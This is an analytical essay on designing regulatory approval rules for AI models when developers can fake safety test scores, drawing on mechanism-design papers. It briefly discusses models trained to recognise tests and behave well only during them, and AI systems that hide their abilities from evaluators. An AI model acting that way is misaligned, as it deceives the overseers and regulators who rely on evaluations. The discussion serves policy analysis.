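In this example, once γ reaches 2, each further doubling halves the regulator's gain. As γ grows, the rule gradually approaches refusing everyone, which is the right policy when scores can be inflated at no cost and the average model is bad.

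A regulator that is unwilling to approve any bad model can use a simpler rule, which Lovén and Tarkoma demonstrate for the case where approval is worth too much to the agent for any bar to work. Suppose approval is worth 0.72 to the agent in their example instead of 0.09. Exaggerating from 40% to 100% costs only 0.36, so even the highest possible bar would let in agents below 40%. But if the overseer approves a report of 100% only half the time, the report is worth only 0.36, and agents below 40% no longer gain by exaggerating that far. In the linear model at γ = 4, this rule would approve a quarter of the good models and no bad ones. The regulator would get 25% of the ideal gain, compared with 42% from the best rule, but a regulator that fears a catastrophe might still prefer it.

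### What happens if indifferent developers fake

The lottery rule makes bad developers exactly indifferent between being honest and faking. A developer at −0.2, for example, comes out 20% ahead either way. Perez-Richet and Skreta assume that indifferent developers do what is best for the regulator, so the bad ones stay honest and the good ones fake. This assumption is standard in the field and often harmless, but here it affects a large share of the applicants.

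Suppose instead that all the indifferent bad developers fake their scores. At γ = 1.5, every developer between −0.5 and 0 submits a score of 1 and is certain to be approved. At γ = 4, every developer between −1 and 0 submits a score of 1 and is approved half the time. In both cases the regulator approves 25% of the bad models.

| | γ = 0.8 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with the best chance of approval | 0.8 or more | 1 | 1 |
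| Good models approved | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Bad models approved | 0% | 4% | 6% |
| Average faking cost for good models, as a share of the value of approval | 40% | 33% | 12.5% |
| Regulator's gain, as a share of the ideal | 100% | 97% | 42% |
| Bad models approved if indifferent developers fake | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| Regulator's gain if indifferent developers fake | 100% | 75% | 0% |

At γ = 4 the regulator then gains nothing, because the models it approves average 0. It would do equally well by refusing everyone, which would also save good developers the expense. At γ = 0.8 this problem doesn't arise, because only a developer exactly at the standard is indifferent.

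It is hard to say what real developers would do if they were indifferent between faking a score and reporting it honestly. Fear of a whistleblower might be enough to keep such a developer honest. But a high safety score can also impress customers and investors, and a developer that valued this even slightly would fake.

The regulator can keep bad developers from being indifferent between faking and honesty by designing the rule as if faking cost slightly less than it does. Suppose γ is 1.5, but the regulator sets the chances of approval for bad scores as though it were 1.6, and gives any score from 0 up to just below 1 a flat 37.5% chance. All bad developers then strictly prefer to be honest. A few good developers close to the standard also find that faking isn't worth it, and take the 37.5% chance. The regulator approves 96% of the good models and 5.6% of the bad ones, and gets 95% of the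 ideal gain, compared with 97% if developers were cooperative. It therefore loses little by removing the indifference, provided it knows γ fairly accurately.

### What the rule costs good developers

The regulator in this model gives no weight to what developers spend. Developers spend the most just where the ideal outcome becomes possible. At γ = 1, good developers spend half the value of approval on average. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) report a similar burden in an example with a different cost function, where the applicant may lose more than half of what it would get if the regulator could see the truth.

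Making faking more expensive never hurts the regulator, but it can hurt developers. At γ = 2, the regulator approves all the good models, and their developers keep 75% of the value of approval after paying for faking. If a new law doubles the cost of faking, γ falls to 1. The regulator's gain rises from 83% of the ideal to 100%, but developers of good models keep only 50%. Doubling the cost again reduces γ to 0.5 and lowers the bar to 0.5, so these developers keep 75% again. A careful developer could therefore have a selfish reason to oppose moderately tougher penalties but support very tough ones.

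The limit on the scale protects good developers. The model allows only scores that some applicant could get honestly. If developers could submit higher scores, the regulator could set the bar at γ, however large γ was, and always reach the ideal outcome. But at γ = 4 the bar would be 4, so even the best AI model in the population would have to fake 3 units, and good developers would spend an average of 87.5% of the value of approval. A refusal test has a maximum score of 100%, but a regulator could ask for a measure with no natural maximum, such as the number of hours an AI model withstands attack.

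Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, find the same danger in hiring, where AI makes it easier to produce a polished application. The employer in their model faces no upper limit on the reports it can demand. If it cares only about whom it hires, it can choose a rule under which producing reports uses up nearly the whole value of the job to applicants. In their example, the employer could have hired the same people without reports, by ranking applicants on their visible qualifications. Since applicants bear the loss, the employer has no reason to prefer the rule that avoids it.

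A regulator that counted developers' spending would choose a different rule. In the model of Li and Qiu, several applicants compete for a limited number of places, the cost of inflating a score rises linearly, and the planner cares about applicants' welfare as well as their quality. When places are plentiful but not enough for everyone, the planner does best to choose at random among applicants near the cut-off. This removes their incentive to inflate and reduces what slightly better applicants have to spend. The planner sometimes picks the worse of two similar applicants, but the loss in quality is small. Approvals for AI models aren't limited in number, so the result doesn't carry over directly. The reasoning about applicants near the cut-off still seems relevant, because in the approval model, the good developers near the cut-off spend the most and have the models worth least to the regulator.

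### When bigger lies cost disproportionately more

With linear costs, the tenth unit of faking costs the same as the first. This simplifies the mathematics, but for many kinds of faking, each additional unit is probably harder than the last, as Kartik's model of lying costs assumes.

The theorem in the 2022 paper requires that one big lie cost no more than two smaller lies that add up to it. Linear costs just satisfy this condition, but quadratic costs, as in the simple version of Kartik's model, violate it. With quadratic costs, faking 2 units at once costs four times as much as faking 1 unit, which is twice as much as faking 1 unit two times.

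The 2024 paper solves the quadratic case separately, given a common technical assumption about how true scores vary. The condition for the ideal outcome stays the same. When faking is too cheap to meet it, good developers still inflate their scores to the top, but now bad developers just below the standard do too, and their models get the same chance of approval as good ones. Bad developers further down inflate part of the way and have a lower chance, and the worst submit their true scores and have no chance. As in the linear case, if faking is cheap enough, the regulator approves good models only some of the time.

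The linear rule, under which the chance of approval rises steadily with the submitted score, no longer keeps bad developers honest, because inflating a score slightly costs almost nothing. Wherever a higher score raises the chance of approval at all, a developer gains by exaggerating a little. The regulator therefore has to expect some exaggeration from bad developers and allow for it when setting the odds of approval.

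### How the rule would fit a safety test

The model can be applied to a refusal test with a standard of 95% and a maximum of 100%, which leaves only 5 points above the standard. If approval of a frontier model is worth $1 billion, the ideal outcome requires faking to cost at least $200 million a point. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is a tiny fraction of that.

Suppose faking cost $1 million a point and true scores were spread evenly from 85% to 100%, which is the earlier example on a different scale. Then γ is 1,000 points, or 200 times the distance from the standard to the top. The best rule would approve a good model 1% of the time, which no regulator or developer would accept. When approval is worth this much and the scale is this short, the practical lesson is to make faking far more expensive before relying on the scores. A test with more room above the standard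 would also help, as long as developers couldn't cheaply fake the extra points.

These dollar figures are illustrative, and a real launch might be worth less. Approval might also be worth much less than the launch if a refusal only meant a delay. A developer that could fix its model and reapply in two months would lose only two months of revenue, so it would have less reason to fake. That would lower γ even if penalties stayed the same.

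The regulator would also have to keep promises that it would be tempted to break once it saw the scores. Under the lottery, a developer that submits −0.2 has in effect admitted that its model is bad, yet the regulator is supposed to approve it one time in five. Perez-Richet and Skreta show that the regulator doesn't need to bind itself if a separate testing body applies the rule and passes on only a recommendation to approve or refuse. At γ = 4, the models that the testing body recommends for approval have an average true score of about 0.33, so a regulator that saw only the recommendation would want to follow it. But the testing body does see the scores, so it would have to commit to running the lottery as announced.

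At γ = 0.8, the regulator must refuse a good model whose true score is 0.5 and whose developer honestly submits 0.5, even though no developer of a bad model submits that score. If the regulator approved models at 0.5, developers of bad models would learn to submit 0.5 as well.

The ideal outcome therefore depends on good developers being willing to inflate their scores. Under California's ban on materially false statements, for example, a company might have to choose between following the law and getting its safe model approved. A regulator could avoid this with a faking-proof rule, under which no developer gains by inflating its score, but the regulator would then have to refuse some good models.

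## Should the rule leave developers no reason to fake at all?

A fixed bar tempts developers to fake because a tiny difference in score separates refusal from approval. If the chance of approval climbs gradually instead, a small lie gains only a little. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2026), in *Falsification-proof non-market allocation mechanisms*, work out how gradual the climb has to be. For every true score s and every other score t, the rule must satisfy

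chance of approval at t − chance of approval at s ≤ cost of faking t when the truth is s,

where the cost is a share of the value of approval. This is the *faking-proof constraint*. If it holds for every pair of scores, no developer can gain by faking.

With linear costs, the chance of approval can rise by at most 1/γ per unit of score. At γ = 1.5, it needs 1.5 units to rise from zero to 100%, and the regulator has to decide where on the scale to put that range. Moving the range down raises the chance of approval for every model in it, which helps if those models are good on average and hurts if they are bad. The best range is therefore the one in which the models' true scores average 0. In the running example, true scores are spread evenly from −2 to 1, so the best range is −0.75 to 0.75.

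The chance of approval is then 37% for a model at −0.2, 50% for a model exactly at the standard, and 77% for a model at 0.4. The regulator approves 81% of good models and 9% of bad ones, and no developer fakes. The regulator gets 81% of the ideal gain, compared with 97% under the earlier rule, which tolerates faking. Nearly one in five approvals goes to a bad model, up from one in thirteen under the earlier rule.

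In much of mechanism design, a designer can replace any rule that leads people to misreport with one that gives them the same results for telling the truth. This is the *revelation principle*. It fails when faking uses up real money, because what good developers spend on faking sets them apart from bad ones. The best test therefore has to induce some good applicants to fake, as Perez-Richet and Skreta found in 2022.

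### Why the first step matters

Faking has *increasing returns* if each additional unit of faking costs less than the one before. The 2026 paper's example is software that cheats an emissions test, which is expensive to develop but cheap to use more aggressively afterwards. Memorising the answers to a test has *decreasing returns* if the questions get harder, because each further answer then takes more effort to learn.

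A faking-proof rule works better when faking has increasing returns. Small lies then cost a lot for what they achieve, so the regulator mainly has to worry about long jumps from bad scores to good ones. The best rule is S-shaped, rising slowly at both ends and steeply around the standard, where steepness best separates good models from bad ones.

A fixed cost of faking has an even stronger effect. In *Online Appendix to Falsification-proof non-market allocation mechanisms* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2026), the chance of approval can jump at the standard by the full fixed cost. Suppose any faking costs 40% of the value of approval, on top of the usual cost per unit at γ = 1.5. The chance of approval can then rise to 30% just below the standard, jump to 70%, and reach 100% at 0.45. The regulator approves 93% of good models and 3% of bad ones, and gets 96% of the ideal gain. If the fixed cost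 equals the whole value of approval, an ordinary bar at the standard is faking-proof.

When faking has decreasing returns, only the cost of the first step matters, because a developer can always stop after a small lie. Under the best rule, the chance of approval rises with the score in a straight line, at a rate set by that cost. With quadratic costs, the first step costs almost nothing, so the line is flat. The regulator then has to treat every score alike, and if the average model is bad, it has to refuse every model.

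Perez-Richet and Skreta consider a penalty in which both the chance of detection and the fine grow with the size of the lie. The growing part of the fine adds nothing to the cost of the first step, so it doesn't help a faking-proof rule. A minimum fine does help. If each unit of faking adds 10 percentage points to the chance of detection, a minimum fine of five times the value of approval lets the chance of approval rise by 50 points per unit.

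A rule that leaves developers no reason to fake also couldn't use a score that they can raise just by giving the AI more attempts at each task, unless someone first fixed the number of attempts.

### What honesty costs the regulator and saves developers

Perez-Richet and Skreta call the regulator's proportional loss the *price of honesty* and the developers' proportional gain the *value of honesty*. At γ = 1.5 in the running example, the price is 16% and the value is 33%. Good developers keep 81% of the value of approval on average when they don't fake, compared with 67% when they do, after subtracting the cost of faking. Bad developers also benefit because their average chance of approval more than doubles, but a regulator concerned with safety is unlikely to count that as an advantage.

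The trade-off looks better at γ = 1, where the rule that tolerates faking is perfect for the regulator but takes half the value of approval from good developers. Under a rule that leaves no reason to fake, the regulator loses 8% and developers keep twice as much. With increasing returns, the trade-off can be better still. In one of the paper's examples, developers gain 144% and the regulator loses 6.25%.

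Under a faking-proof rule, nobody gains by faking, but with linear costs many developers don't lose by it either. At γ = 1.5, every developer between −0.75 and 0.75 would do as well by faking a score of 0.75 as by being honest. If they all faked it, the regulator would approve 37.5% of bad models and get only 44% of the ideal gain. As with the faking-tolerant rule, the regulator can guard against this by assuming that faking is slightly cheaper than it is. If it draws the climb as though γ were 1.6, developers strictly prefer honesty, and the regulator gets 79% of the ideal gain.

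Once γ reaches 2 in this example, the two rules can have the same wording. At γ = 4, for instance, under both rules the chance of approval can rise in a straight line from zero at a score of −1 to 50% at a score of 1. The regulator gets 33% of the ideal gain if good developers report honestly and 42% if they fake a score of 1. Good developers break even on faking, so the published rule doesn't determine which they do. A regulator that wants honesty must make the line slightly flatter. One that wants good developers to fake can reduce the chance of approval for good scores under 1.

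### When is honesty worth the price?

The answer depends partly on what the regulator counts as a cost. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, give an example in which applicants score from 1 to 100, those with 50 or more are qualified, and each extra point costs a third of the value of acceptance. A bar at 52 makes no mistakes, but an applicant at 50 has to spend two-thirds of the value of acceptance and an applicant at 51 one-third. A second rule accepts applicants at 49 with probability one-third, those at 50 with probability two-thirds, and everyone above 50, so nobody gains by faking. With one applicant at each score, the second rule makes two-thirds of a mistake on average, while the bar at 52 wastes spending equal to the value of one acceptance. If waste and mistakes count equally, the second rule is better. Braverman and Garg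 prove that this holds generally for costs like these when the aim is to maximize accuracy minus the spending of qualified applicants.

Perez-Richet and Skreta's *honesty condition* covers more cases. It applies when faking has constant or increasing returns, and it guarantees that the best rule makes everyone honest. Four things make it easier to meet:

- The regulator cares more about developers' welfare.
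- The regulator cares more about the harm that faking does to others.
- Faking is more expensive.
- The score is less closely related to what the regulator cares about, so the extra accuracy that faking buys is worth less.

Perez-Richet and Skreta give several reasons why faking might harm others. After German transplant doctors exaggerated how ill their patients were, organ donations fell by 20–40%. In a set of slides, *Fraud-proof non-market allocation mechanisms*, they add that Boston and Chicago abandoned a method of assigning school places partly because families could manipulate it. Inflated scores also stop being useful to anyone else. Under the faking-tolerant rule at γ = 1.5, every good model ends up with a score of 1, so a hospital choosing between two approved models would learn nothing from their scores.

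In the running example with γ = 0.8, the condition holds if a developer that spends the full value of approval on faking harms the public as much as losing a model with a true score of 0.8 would. That is a lot of harm, though not absurd if faking also undermines trust in every other safety score. At γ = 1.5, concern about such harm isn't enough to satisfy the condition, because true scores only go up to 1. The regulator would also have to care enough about developers' profits to lower its standard to −0.5. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so honesty could still be best when it fails. But a safety regulator probably shouldn't accept an argument for honesty that depends on approving worse models for their developers' sake.

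The fourth factor may be the most relevant to AI. If a refusal test is a poor predictor of whether a model will cause serious harm, there is little point in making developers spend heavily to improve the sorting. A weak test is also a reason to rely less on its score under either rule.

### When one wrong approval could be a catastrophe

So far, approving a model at −0.5 has done as much harm as approving one at 0.5 has done good. If the harm from every bad approval counted ten times as much, the old faking-tolerant rule would leave the regulator worse off at γ = 4 than refusing everyone.

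The best rule becomes much stricter. Under tenfold weighting, the models above −0.32 average 0, so only those have any chance of approval. The highest chance of approval falls from 50% to 33%. The regulator approves 33% of good models and about 0.6% of bad ones, down from 50% and 6%. One approval in 27 goes to a bad model, down from one in five.

A faking-proof rule approves 0.6% of bad models, the same share as the faking-tolerant rule, but only 20% of good ones. The faking-tolerant rule gives every good model the highest chance of approval, which the faking-proof rule reserves for models with a true score of 1.

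| | Good models approved | Bad models approved | Regulator's gain, as a share of the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.5, equal weights, faking tolerated | 100% | 4% | 97% |
| γ = 1.5, equal weights, faking-proof | 81% | 9% | 81% |
| γ = 1.5, tenfold weight, faking tolerated | 88% | 2% | 81% |
| γ = 1.5, tenfold weight, faking-proof | 54% | 2% | 58% |
| γ = 4, equal weights, faking tolerated | 50% | 6% | 42% |
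| γ = 4, equal weights, faking-proof | 38% | 6% | 33% |
| γ = 4, tenfold weight, faking tolerated | 33% | 0.6% | 30% |
| γ = 4, tenfold weight, faking-proof | 20% | 0.6% | 22% |

A regulator that fears catastrophe therefore loses more by insisting on a faking-proof rule. At γ = 1.5, the loss rises from 16% to 28%. The two kinds of rule differ most when faking costs enough to make the ideal outcome possible. At γ = 0.8, the bar at 0.8 still works perfectly, whatever weight the regulator puts on mistakes, while a faking-proof rule that kept out every bad model would have to refuse 40% of the good ones.

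All these figures assume that indifferent developers do what suits the regulator and that the regulator knows γ. A regulator worried about catastrophe has more reason than most to leave a margin for error in both assumptions.

Somebody also has to choose the weight, and drug regulation offers a method. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025) describes how Isakov and colleagues set the statistical threshold for a trial by balancing two kinds of mistake, approving a drug that doesn't work and rejecting one that does. This would be much harder for frontier AI, because there is no record of past catastrophes from which to estimate their harm. The tenfold weight is only an illustration, and the right weight could be far higher for a model that might help someone start a pandemic. At γ = 4, as the weight grows without limit, the faking-tolerant rule approves a quarter of good models and no bad ones,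 while the faking-proof rule approves an eighth of good models.

### Could a regulator approve models by lottery?

The faking-proof rule always needs a lottery. The other rule needs one unless faking is expensive enough for a simple bar to work. In computer science, *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) similarly reports that choosing at random between two decision rules works better than the best single rule when gaming costs are in an intermediate range.

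Governments already use lotteries, including some in which the odds depend on a score. The United States is replacing its purely random draw for H-1B work visas with one that favours higher-paid jobs. The National Law Review reports that a job at the highest wage level gets four entries. According to Akin Gump's *Major H-1B Visa Changes*, the Department of Homeland Security defended the plan by saying that lower-paid workers would still have a chance, whereas a 2021 proposal would have all but excluded the lowest-paid.

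A lottery can even be the legally safer choice. When Minnesota was preparing to license cannabis businesses, its regulators wanted to choose licensees by lottery instead of by points because they thought points would attract more lawsuits, according to MMJDaily's *Governor to support adjusting state's cannabis law to avoid lawsuits over licensing*.

These lotteries ration something scarce among applicants who could all reasonably receive it. Connecticut officials check whether the winners of the cannabis licence draw are eligible and disqualify those who aren't, according to the state Department of Consumer Protection's *How does the lottery and review process for license applications work*. An AI regulator would have no quota to fill, and would be drawing lots over whether to release a model it knew had failed the standard.

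That looks more like a judge tossing a coin to decide a case. Samaha, in *Randomization in adjudication*, calls this one of the most serious forms of judicial misconduct, even though judges tolerate lotteries for military drafts and use them to assign cases to one another. Braverman and Garg also mention that the law may require identical applicants to receive identical outcomes. American courts can overturn agency decisions that are arbitrary or capricious, and a developer that lost the draw to a competitor with the same score would have an obvious complaint. A statute that expressly authorised the lottery would answer much of that complaint, but it is hard to imagine a legislature passing one that explicitly provided for some unsafe models to win.

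### Limited release instead of a lottery

A regulator could replace each probability of a full launch with an equal share of the market. The developer of a model that scores −0.2, for example, could serve 20% of the market instead of getting a 20% chance to serve all of it. Models with the same score would then get the same treatment. Companies already do something similar. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) describes it as standard practice for AI companies to make the degree of deployment depend on evaluation results.

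The substitution is exact only if both the developer's profit and the harm to the public are proportional to the size of the release, and profit may not be. If the most valuable fifth of customers bring in half the revenue, serving only them is worth as much to the developer as a 50% chance of full approval. Bad developers then have more to gain from a middling score, so the regulator would have to set the limits by revenue rather than customer numbers.

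Catastrophic harm is even less likely to be proportional. Suppose ten people in the market would use a dangerous model to cause a disaster. If a random fifth of the market gets access, there is an 89% chance that at least one of them is included. Under the lottery, that chance is only 20%. A limited release to the general public could therefore be much more dangerous than the lottery it replaces.

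Releasing a model only to vetted customers may remove almost all of the danger if none of the ten pass the vetting. A model that fails the standard for a public launch might then be well worth releasing to hospitals or security researchers. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners in June, which shows that a company can restrict access this way, at least when it runs the model on its own servers. Developers can't do this once anyone can download the model's weights.

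The regulator can also vary what a model may do, for example by withholding internet access. Bergemann and colleagues study this for an AI system whose abilities and goals are uncertain, and which can hide its abilities but can't pretend to have more. If more capable systems have better-aligned goals, tailoring permissions to the evaluation works as well as knowing everything about the system. If more capable systems have worse goals, the best policy is to give every system the same permissions. The applicant in their model is the AI system, not its developer, but the result is still a reason not to assume that graded permissions always help.

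### Would the regulator keep its word?

Once developers have submitted honest scores, the regulator can see which models are good. At γ = 1.5, the faking-proof rule gives it 81% of the ideal gain, and it could raise that to 100% by instead approving every good model and refusing every bad one. But if developers expected it to do this, three-quarters of those with bad models would fake a passing score, and the regulator would do worse than if it refused everyone.

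The faking-tolerant rule gives the regulator less reason to break its promise. Good developers have already pushed their scores to the top, so the regulator can gain only another 3 percentage points by refusing the bad models that would have won the lottery. Still, an official who released one of those models would struggle to explain the decision after an accident.

Braverman and Garg prove that whenever a randomised rule is more accurate than every fixed bar, the decision-maker could do better still by abandoning it after applicants have acted. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019) finds the same problem without randomisation. A decision-maker can discourage manipulation by promising to give a score less weight, say 0.6. People then manipulate the score less, so it becomes more informative. The data might now justify a weight of 0.75, which would tempt the decision-maker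 to break the promise.

A regulator that deals with the same few developers every year has some reason to protect its reputation, but with so few applicants, developers would struggle to tell whether it was keeping its word. If five bad models each have a 20% chance of approval, a fair draw will still reject all five about 33% of the time. A public draw would solve that problem, but it would also make it public that the regulator was releasing models below its own standard. Limited release to vetted customers avoids much of the difficulty, because the regulator may still want to allow it after seeing the score.

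Braverman and Garg suggest letting the randomness come from the evidence, since it is easier to commit to a noisy test than to ignore information one already has. For example, a testing body could draw 20 dangerous requests at random after the developer had fixed the model, and pass any model that complied with at most one. A model that refuses 99% of such requests would pass 98% of the time, one that refuses 95% would pass 74%, and one that refuses 90% would pass 39%. The chance of approval rises gradually with the refusal rate, but the official sees only a pass or a fail and never has to approve a model that failed. The regulator would have to resist ordering a longer test, and somebody other than the developer would have to draw the requests.

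## Do free statements add anything to costly scores?

The approval rules so far use only the submitted score. Developers also tell regulators many things that cost nothing to say, such as who will use a model or how carefully they trained it. Such statements are useless on their own, like the letter in the first example, but a regulator could use one alongside a score to decide how to interpret the score or which evidence to ask for.

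Perez-Richet and Skreta (2024) set out the most general arrangement of this kind. The developer first states everything it knows. The regulator then asks for a particular score, possibly a false one and possibly chosen by lottery, and applies an approval rule that can depend on the statement. Similarly, anyone can list a degree on a CV, but the employer can then ask for the certificate, which is harder to fake.

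### When the score is enough

Suppose a regulator gives a model that scores 90 a 60% chance of approval if its developer says it is for hospitals, and a 50% chance if the developer says it is for the general public. Every developer whose model scores 90 will say "hospitals". To get honest answers, the regulator has to make the chance the same for both uses, and then asking doesn't help it decide which models to approve.

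The *score-based principle* of Perez-Richet and Skreta generalizes this. It requires that the regulator not pick the requested score at random and that preferences be separable. Separability means that all developers rank the possible decisions the same way, and that when they like two decisions equally, the regulator's choice between them doesn't depend on which developer it faces. Under these conditions, any rule that also uses statements can be replaced by one that uses only scores, leaving developers equally well off and the regulator at least as well off. If the regulator can only approve or refuse, and every developer wants approval, preferences are separable.

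Separability can fail once there is a third option, such as a limited release. Suppose a release only to hospitals is worth 90% of full approval to a developer that sells to hospitals, but 20% to one that sells to the public. The regulator could offer developers with the same score a choice between a guaranteed limited release and a 50% chance of full approval. The first developer would choose the limited release and the second would choose the gamble, so the regulator would learn who their customers are. It can believe what their choices indicate because each developer would do worse with the other's option.

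Free statements don't help under a faking-proof rule. Under such a rule, the regulator asks every developer for its true score, so the request is not random. As Perez-Richet and Skreta explain in the online appendix to their 2026 paper, applicants with the same true score will all claim whatever gives them the best chance. The regulator can still use facts it observes for itself. For example, it could have one rule for models with downloadable weights and another for models that run only on the developer's servers.

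### An example in which asking helps

Perez-Richet and Skreta also give an example in which free statements do help. A college cares about applicants' scores and about whether they like football, which only the applicants know. In an AI version, the private fact could be whether the developer intends the model for contained use, such as inside a few laboratories, or for open use by anyone. The four kinds of developer are equally common.

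| True score | Intended use | Regulator's gain from approval |
|---|---|---|
| High | Contained | 4 |
| High | Open | 2 |
| Low | Contained | 3 |
| Low | Open | −1 |

Every developer gains 1 from approval and loses 1 if it fakes a high score. The regulator wants to approve everyone except the developer with a low score and an open use.

The regulator can do this by approving high scores and refusing low ones. The contained-use developer with a low score fakes a high one, which uses up everything it gains from approval, and the open-use developer with a low score doesn't fake. The regulator gains 2.25 per applicant on average. This result relies heavily on luck, or on the usual assumption about indifferent developers, because the two developers with low scores are in the same position and break even on faking, yet the contained-use developer has to fake while the open-use developer has to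 be honest.

Now suppose the regulator dislikes the wasted spending. In the example, its loss is one-sixth of the square of the cost. Perez-Richet and Skreta don't add up the payoffs, but their solution is the best one if the cost is the contained-use developer's expected spending and the loss is subtracted from the average gain. The simple rule then yields 2.25 − 0.167, or about 2.083. Approving everybody would avoid the waste but also approve the bad model, for an average of 2.

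The regulator does slightly better by asking about intended use first. If a developer with a low score claims contained use, the regulator chooses at random what to ask for. It asks for the true low score 25% of the time and for a high score, which the developer has to fake, 75% of the time. It approves the model if the developer submits what it asked for. A developer that admits to a low score and an open use gets a 25% chance of approval without faking anything. Developers with high scores get approval as before.

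The contained-use developer now expects to spend 0.75 instead of 1, which cuts the regulator's loss from 0.167 to 0.094. Approving the bad model a quarter of the time causes a loss of 0.0625 per applicant. The total comes to about 2.094.

Each part of the arrangement is necessary. The two developers with low scores look identical, so the regulator needs the statement to treat them differently. If the regulator always accepted a low score from any developer that claimed contained use, the open-use developer would make the same claim and be sure of approval. With the coin toss, that lie gives the open-use developer a 25% chance of free approval. The rest of the time it would have to fake a high score, which costs as much as approval is worth. The regulator therefore has to offer it the same 25% chance for telling the truth.

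This arrangement raises the regulator's payoff by only half a percent. Even that gain depends on the squared cost, under which cutting the spending by a quarter removes 44% of the loss. If the regulator minded every unit of waste equally, its best choice would be either the simple bar or approving everyone, and neither needs a statement. The regulator would also have to approve some developers that admitted their model was bad, and make others fake a score even though it believed their statements. If it could enforce "contained use only" as a condition of approval, it wouldn't need this arrangement, because a developer that wanted open use would gain nothing by claiming otherwise.

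### Statements that point to evidence

Free statements are more useful when the regulator can check some things but not everything. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, studied a speaker who wants a listener to accept a request. Whether the listener should accept depends on two facts. The speaker knows both, but the listener can check only one. The check always reveals the truth, so it provides hard evidence.

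Suppose a model's true scores on two tests are each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the model deserves approval if they add up to at least 1. A regulator that ignores the developer can run the first test and approve any model that scores at least 0.5, but it will be wrong 25% of the time. If it lets the developer choose the test and requires a score of two-thirds, it will be wrong only 17% of the time. The bar has to be higher because the developer will choose the test with the better score whether or not the model is good. The regulator will still reject a model with 0.6 on both tests and approve one with 0.7 and 0.1, but Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no other rule makes fewer mistakes.

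A free statement can make a useless check useful. Suppose a lawyer argues that two witnesses contradict each other, and the judge can question only one. Each witness has ten possible stories, and all combinations are equally likely. Hearing one story doesn't help the judge guess whether the other matches it. But the judge can make the lawyer state both stories and then toss a coin to decide which witness to question. If the stories match, the lawyer has to lie about one of them, and the judge catches the lie half the time. The judge makes a mistake in 5% of cases, compared with 9% under the best rule without a coin toss.

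Glazer and Rubinstein also show that the listener can have good reason to follow the best rule without having promised to, unlike the regulator in the college example. This works only if speakers spread their lies in the right way, and economists at the University of Nottingham point out that it could easily go wrong.

Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2020), in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, had 192 people play two versions of the game for 30 rounds. In each round, a sender saw two cards numbered from 1 to 9 and told a receiver what they were, truthfully or not. The hand was good if the cards added up to at least 11. The receiver then saw one card and accepted or refused the hand. Receivers earned 50p for each correct decision, and senders earned 50p whenever the receiver accepted. In one version the receiver chose which card to see, and in the other the sender did.

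The theory's best rule for the receiver is to check the card with the higher claim and accept if that card is at least 7. Suppose a sender claims a 7 and a 4, and the check shows that the 7 is real. If senders with a 7 always claim just enough to reach 11, the other card is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4. Only the 4 makes the hand good, so the receiver should refuse, even though the rule is to accept.

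The rule did well in practice. Senders told the truth about bad hands less than 20% of the time, but most of those with a high card reported it honestly and exaggerated the other card. Burdea and colleagues calculated how well various strategies would have done against these senders when the receiver chose the card.

| Receiver's strategy | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Always refuse | 56% |
| Ignore the claims, check a random card and accept 6 or more | 75% |
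| Check the card with the higher claim and accept 7 or more | 82% |
| The same, but also refuse if that claim was false or the claims add up to less than 11 | 85% |
| What receivers actually did | 78% |

Using free statements well therefore raised accuracy from 75% to 85%. Most of the improvement came from knowing which card to check, and the rest from catching false claims and believing senders who admitted to a bad hand. When a lie was discovered, the hand was bad about 90% of the time. The actual receivers got only a small part of this benefit, largely because they checked the lower claim about a third of the time.

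When senders chose which card to show, they showed the higher one 96% of the time. Receivers made correct decisions 77% of the time, which was not significantly different from the rate in the other version. In this version, accepting any card of 7 or more would have been right 81% of the time. Using the claims as well would have added only about one percentage point, because senders had usually already shown the better card.

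These players were mostly inexperienced and had little at stake. Real regulators and developers would have more time to learn, and developers would also have much more reason to.

### Asking for many signals

When a single score is easy to fake, a regulator can ask for more than one. *Signalling, screening and costly misrepresentation* (Deneckere and Severinov, 2022) studies applicants who send several signals. According to Perez-Richet and Skreta's summary, using several signals greatly widens the range of outcomes a designer can achieve, and the outcome can be nearly efficient even when misrepresentation costs are small.

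Suppose each false report costs a developer 5% of the value of approval, and true reports cost nothing. A developer that had to falsify 21 reports to get an unsafe model approved would spend 105% of what approval is worth, so it wouldn't try. Completely free statements can't deter it this way, because 21 of them still cost nothing.

Many signals would also help in the running example at γ = 4. Suppose the regulator asks for five scores instead of one, and each reflects the model's true quality and has to be faked separately. Faking then costs five times as much, so γ falls to 0.8, which is low enough for the ideal outcome if the regulator sets the same bar on every score. Good developers would bear much of the cost of this improvement, spending about three times as much on faking as before.

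The argument depends mostly on the assumption that a developer must fake each score separately. A developer that trained its model to recognise tests and behave well during them might improve all five scores at once. Five refusal tests with slightly different wording would then be little better than one. A regulator would do better to combine different kinds of evidence, such as a refusal test, a trial with human volunteers and records from an earlier limited release.

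Honest developers can also fail by bad luck. If a safe model has a 98% chance of passing each of 21 independent tests, it has only a 65% chance of passing them all. The regulator could instead run 24 tests and allow two failures, which would let a safe model through 99% of the time. If an unsafe model would fail every test without faking, its developer would still have to fake 22 results, at a cost of 110% of the value of approval. Real tests cost money to run, though, so even honest developers would pay something for each extra test.

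### What a safety case could contribute

A *safety case* is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It breaks that claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. British regulators have long required safety cases for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms, and AI developers could submit them along with their scores.

Without its evidence, a developer's argument is a free statement. By the score-based principle, a regulator that can only approve or refuse shouldn't give a model a better chance of approval because its developer argues well. But the regulator could use the argument to choose the next test, as in Glazer and Rubinstein's model. How much this helps depends on how the argument's claims relate to each other.

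Suppose a developer claims that its model can't help anyone make a biological weapon, because the model lacks the necessary knowledge and because filters would block the requests. Either reason would be enough. The regulator can reliably test only one of them. Each reason may be true or false, and all four combinations are equally likely. If the regulator chooses which reason to test, it will be wrong 25% of the time. If the developer has to name its stronger reason and the regulator tests that one, the regulator will never be wrong, because a developer with at least one true reason will name it and a developer with none will fail the test.

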